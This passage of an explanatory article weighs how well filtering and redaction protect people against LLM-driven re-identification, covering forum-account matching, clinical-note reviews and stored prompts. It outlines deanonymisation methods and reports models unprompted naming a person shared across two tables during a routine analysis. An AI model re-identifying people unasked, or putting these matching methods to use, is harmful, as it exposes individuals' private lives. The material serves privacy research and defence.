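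Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy to 34.2%. But several attackers noticed the contradictions, attributed them to errors in the transcript, and named the right person anyway. Replacing only some of the clues can therefore fail against a model that weighs all the evidence.

These rates don't apply to the general population, because people who invite questions on Reddit have unusually large public profiles. Even among them, the attackers confidently identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors on average. Wrong answers can also do harm, since the person named might be blamed for a stranger's remarks. When the right person appeared in the search results but the attacker failed to pick them, 82% of its answers named someone else.

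### Matching online accounts

Lermen and colleagues also tested larger groups for which they knew the right answers. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. Another model then searched the web for each person. It identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each search cost $1 to $4.

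This resembles redaction by an accurate detector, although the researchers deliberately left in employers, schools and the names of people the users knew. A stricter filter would have removed some of those.

In a second test, the software had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. It summarized what each person had disclosed, found the most similar summaries, and compared the best candidates in detail. When the researchers set it to leave uncertain profiles unmatched, so that 99% of the matches it made would be correct, it matched 45.1% of the profiles. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on Netflix film ratings, matched 0.1%.

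These figures probably overstate the risk to people who are trying to stay anonymous. Users who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile have little reason to hide their job or town, and every profile in the second test had a matching account. Using Reddit accounts, the researchers estimated that if only one in 10,000 had a match, their software would still find about 9% of the matches, and 90% of its answers would be correct.

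The software matched a much larger share of users when it had more text to compare. In another test, it matched people's comments in Reddit's main film forum with their comments in smaller film forums. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both the main forum and the smaller ones, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

### Evidence about real patients

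According to a review focused on Britain, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025), no one has published a comparable attack on real patients' notes. The review cites an earlier survey that found six published attacks on health data of any kind. None involved clinical text, and researchers carried out most of them to show that re-identification was possible. Only one targeted data that met a recognized de-identification standard, and it identified about 13 people in every 100,000.

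The review also found no known case of harm to a patient from de-identified health data shared in Britain, and no reports of re-identification from MIMIC-III, a set of American hospital records that many researchers have used for years. A separate American study examined more than 90 million health records that leaked or were stolen between 2019 and 2021 and found no instance of re-identification or harm. That last result is weak evidence about filtering, because most of the records came from hospitals' servers or email, and many presumably still had names on them.

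A lack of reports is weak evidence, because someone who identifies a neighbour in a dataset has no reason to announce it, and the neighbour may never find out. The review, published in February 2025, also predates the attacks on Anthropic's interviews, which showed what a model with web search could do.

#### What an attacker would need

The review's stronger argument is that restricted access makes misuse difficult. British hospitals generally keep such text in a secure data environment, a system where approved researchers can analyse records but can't take them away. To misuse a record, an attacker would have to work for a trusted organisation, complete training and get a project approved. They would then have to find a distinctive record and link it to outside information, which they can't import without permission.

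Ford and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities:

P(identification) = P(the filter misses an identifier) × P(the attacker recognizes it as real) × P(the attacker gets access).

The best detectors miss 1% to 3% of identifiers. If the hospital has used surrogates, a reader can seldom tell which names are real. Strict access controls make the third probability small, so the product of all three is close to zero.

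But the formula covers only identifiers that the filter should have removed. A note about the only vet in Ardmore could identify her even if the filter missed nothing, and the formula would give a risk of zero. Elsewhere in the review, Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. They also cite a study of discharge summaries from Edinburgh hospitals, which found that the risk increases when a dataset contains several records for one patient. Palacios and colleagues argue that a named specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment could together identify a child with cancer.

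Access controls reduce this risk, though less completely. They prevent an attacker from matching thousands of records against an electoral roll, but an approved researcher could remember one striking detail and look it up at home. Ford and colleagues' conclusion that the risk is very low is therefore persuasive for secure environments, but it doesn't extend to text that anyone can download. At least one of the review's authors works for Akrivia Health, a company that prepares patient records for research, and the review presents the company's system as an example of good practice.

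### What a zero-tolerance filter adds

A zero-tolerance filter stops an indirect clue only if the same message contains something the detector marks. If Dana deletes her name, order number and address from her blocked complaint and resends it, the filter will pass the remark about the only vet.

Blocking therefore protects indirect clues only incidentally, and it protects them least when a careful user has already removed the obvious identifiers. LLM-Redactor's results on implied identity showed that redaction protects these clues no better.

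For a dataset, zero tolerance would mean dropping every document in which the filter detects personal information. None of these studies tested that policy, but it would probably have protected more of the people in Wen and Li's transcripts than masking did, since an unpublished transcript can't identify anyone. The transcripts in which Presidio found nothing would remain, and they could still describe a recognizable career.

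An operator could use a detector that finds the clues themselves. Wen and Li trained a small model to mark the passages that attackers had relied on. Removing those passages changed 2.64% of the characters and cut the attackers' average accuracy from 75.1% to 35.1%. The detector is useful for redaction but would be hard to use for blocking. People mention their jobs, towns and projects so often that blocking every message with such a clue would stop a large share of ordinary requests.

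### Published datasets and single prompts

The attacks on interviews and forum accounts used publicly available text, while far fewer people can read a prompt sent to a model company under contract.

| Where the text is | Who can read it | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published dataset | Anyone, indefinitely | A model with web search |
| Secure research environment | Approved researchers | Approval, and outside knowledge of a patient |
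| One prompt under contract | The provider's systems and authorised staff | Access to the provider's systems while they hold the text |
| A year of stored prompts | The same systems and staff | The same access, but with many more clues to work from |

A publisher can't take a dataset back once people have copied it, and the risk of identification grows with time. Li notes that some of the scientists described unfinished papers, which will become searchable when they appear. Attackers can also run every record through a model and keep only the confident answers. For the six best attackers in Wen and Li's test, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. Anyone who publishes conversations therefore has to consider the most recognizable person in the collection as well as the average one.

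When a user sends a single prompt, the provider may already know their identity from the account, so hiding clues about the user achieves little. The clues matter more for other people, such as Dana's father, and for staff of the pharmacy's provider, who would otherwise see only the pharmacy's account. To identify Dana, a staff member would have to read her message and decide to look her up, or an intruder would have to steal it. A contract that forbids storage makes both less likely, whether or not a detector recognizes the clue. The success rates above don't estimate how often this happens.

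Stored prompts are riskier because clues from many conversations can be combined. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a model with web search 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The model correctly named one person by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the timing of events mentioned in the chats. The researchers had selected the 30 conversations from 1,916 because they contained private information, so the result shows that such identification is possible but does not measure how common it is.

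A model may also identify people when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one with names and one without, and asked for an ordinary business analysis. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out that person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. Instructing Claude to protect privacy reduced its rate to 7% but made its analysis slightly worse. If the pharmacy asked an assistant to compare its redacted complaints with its customer list, the assistant might put Dana's name back without anyone intending it.
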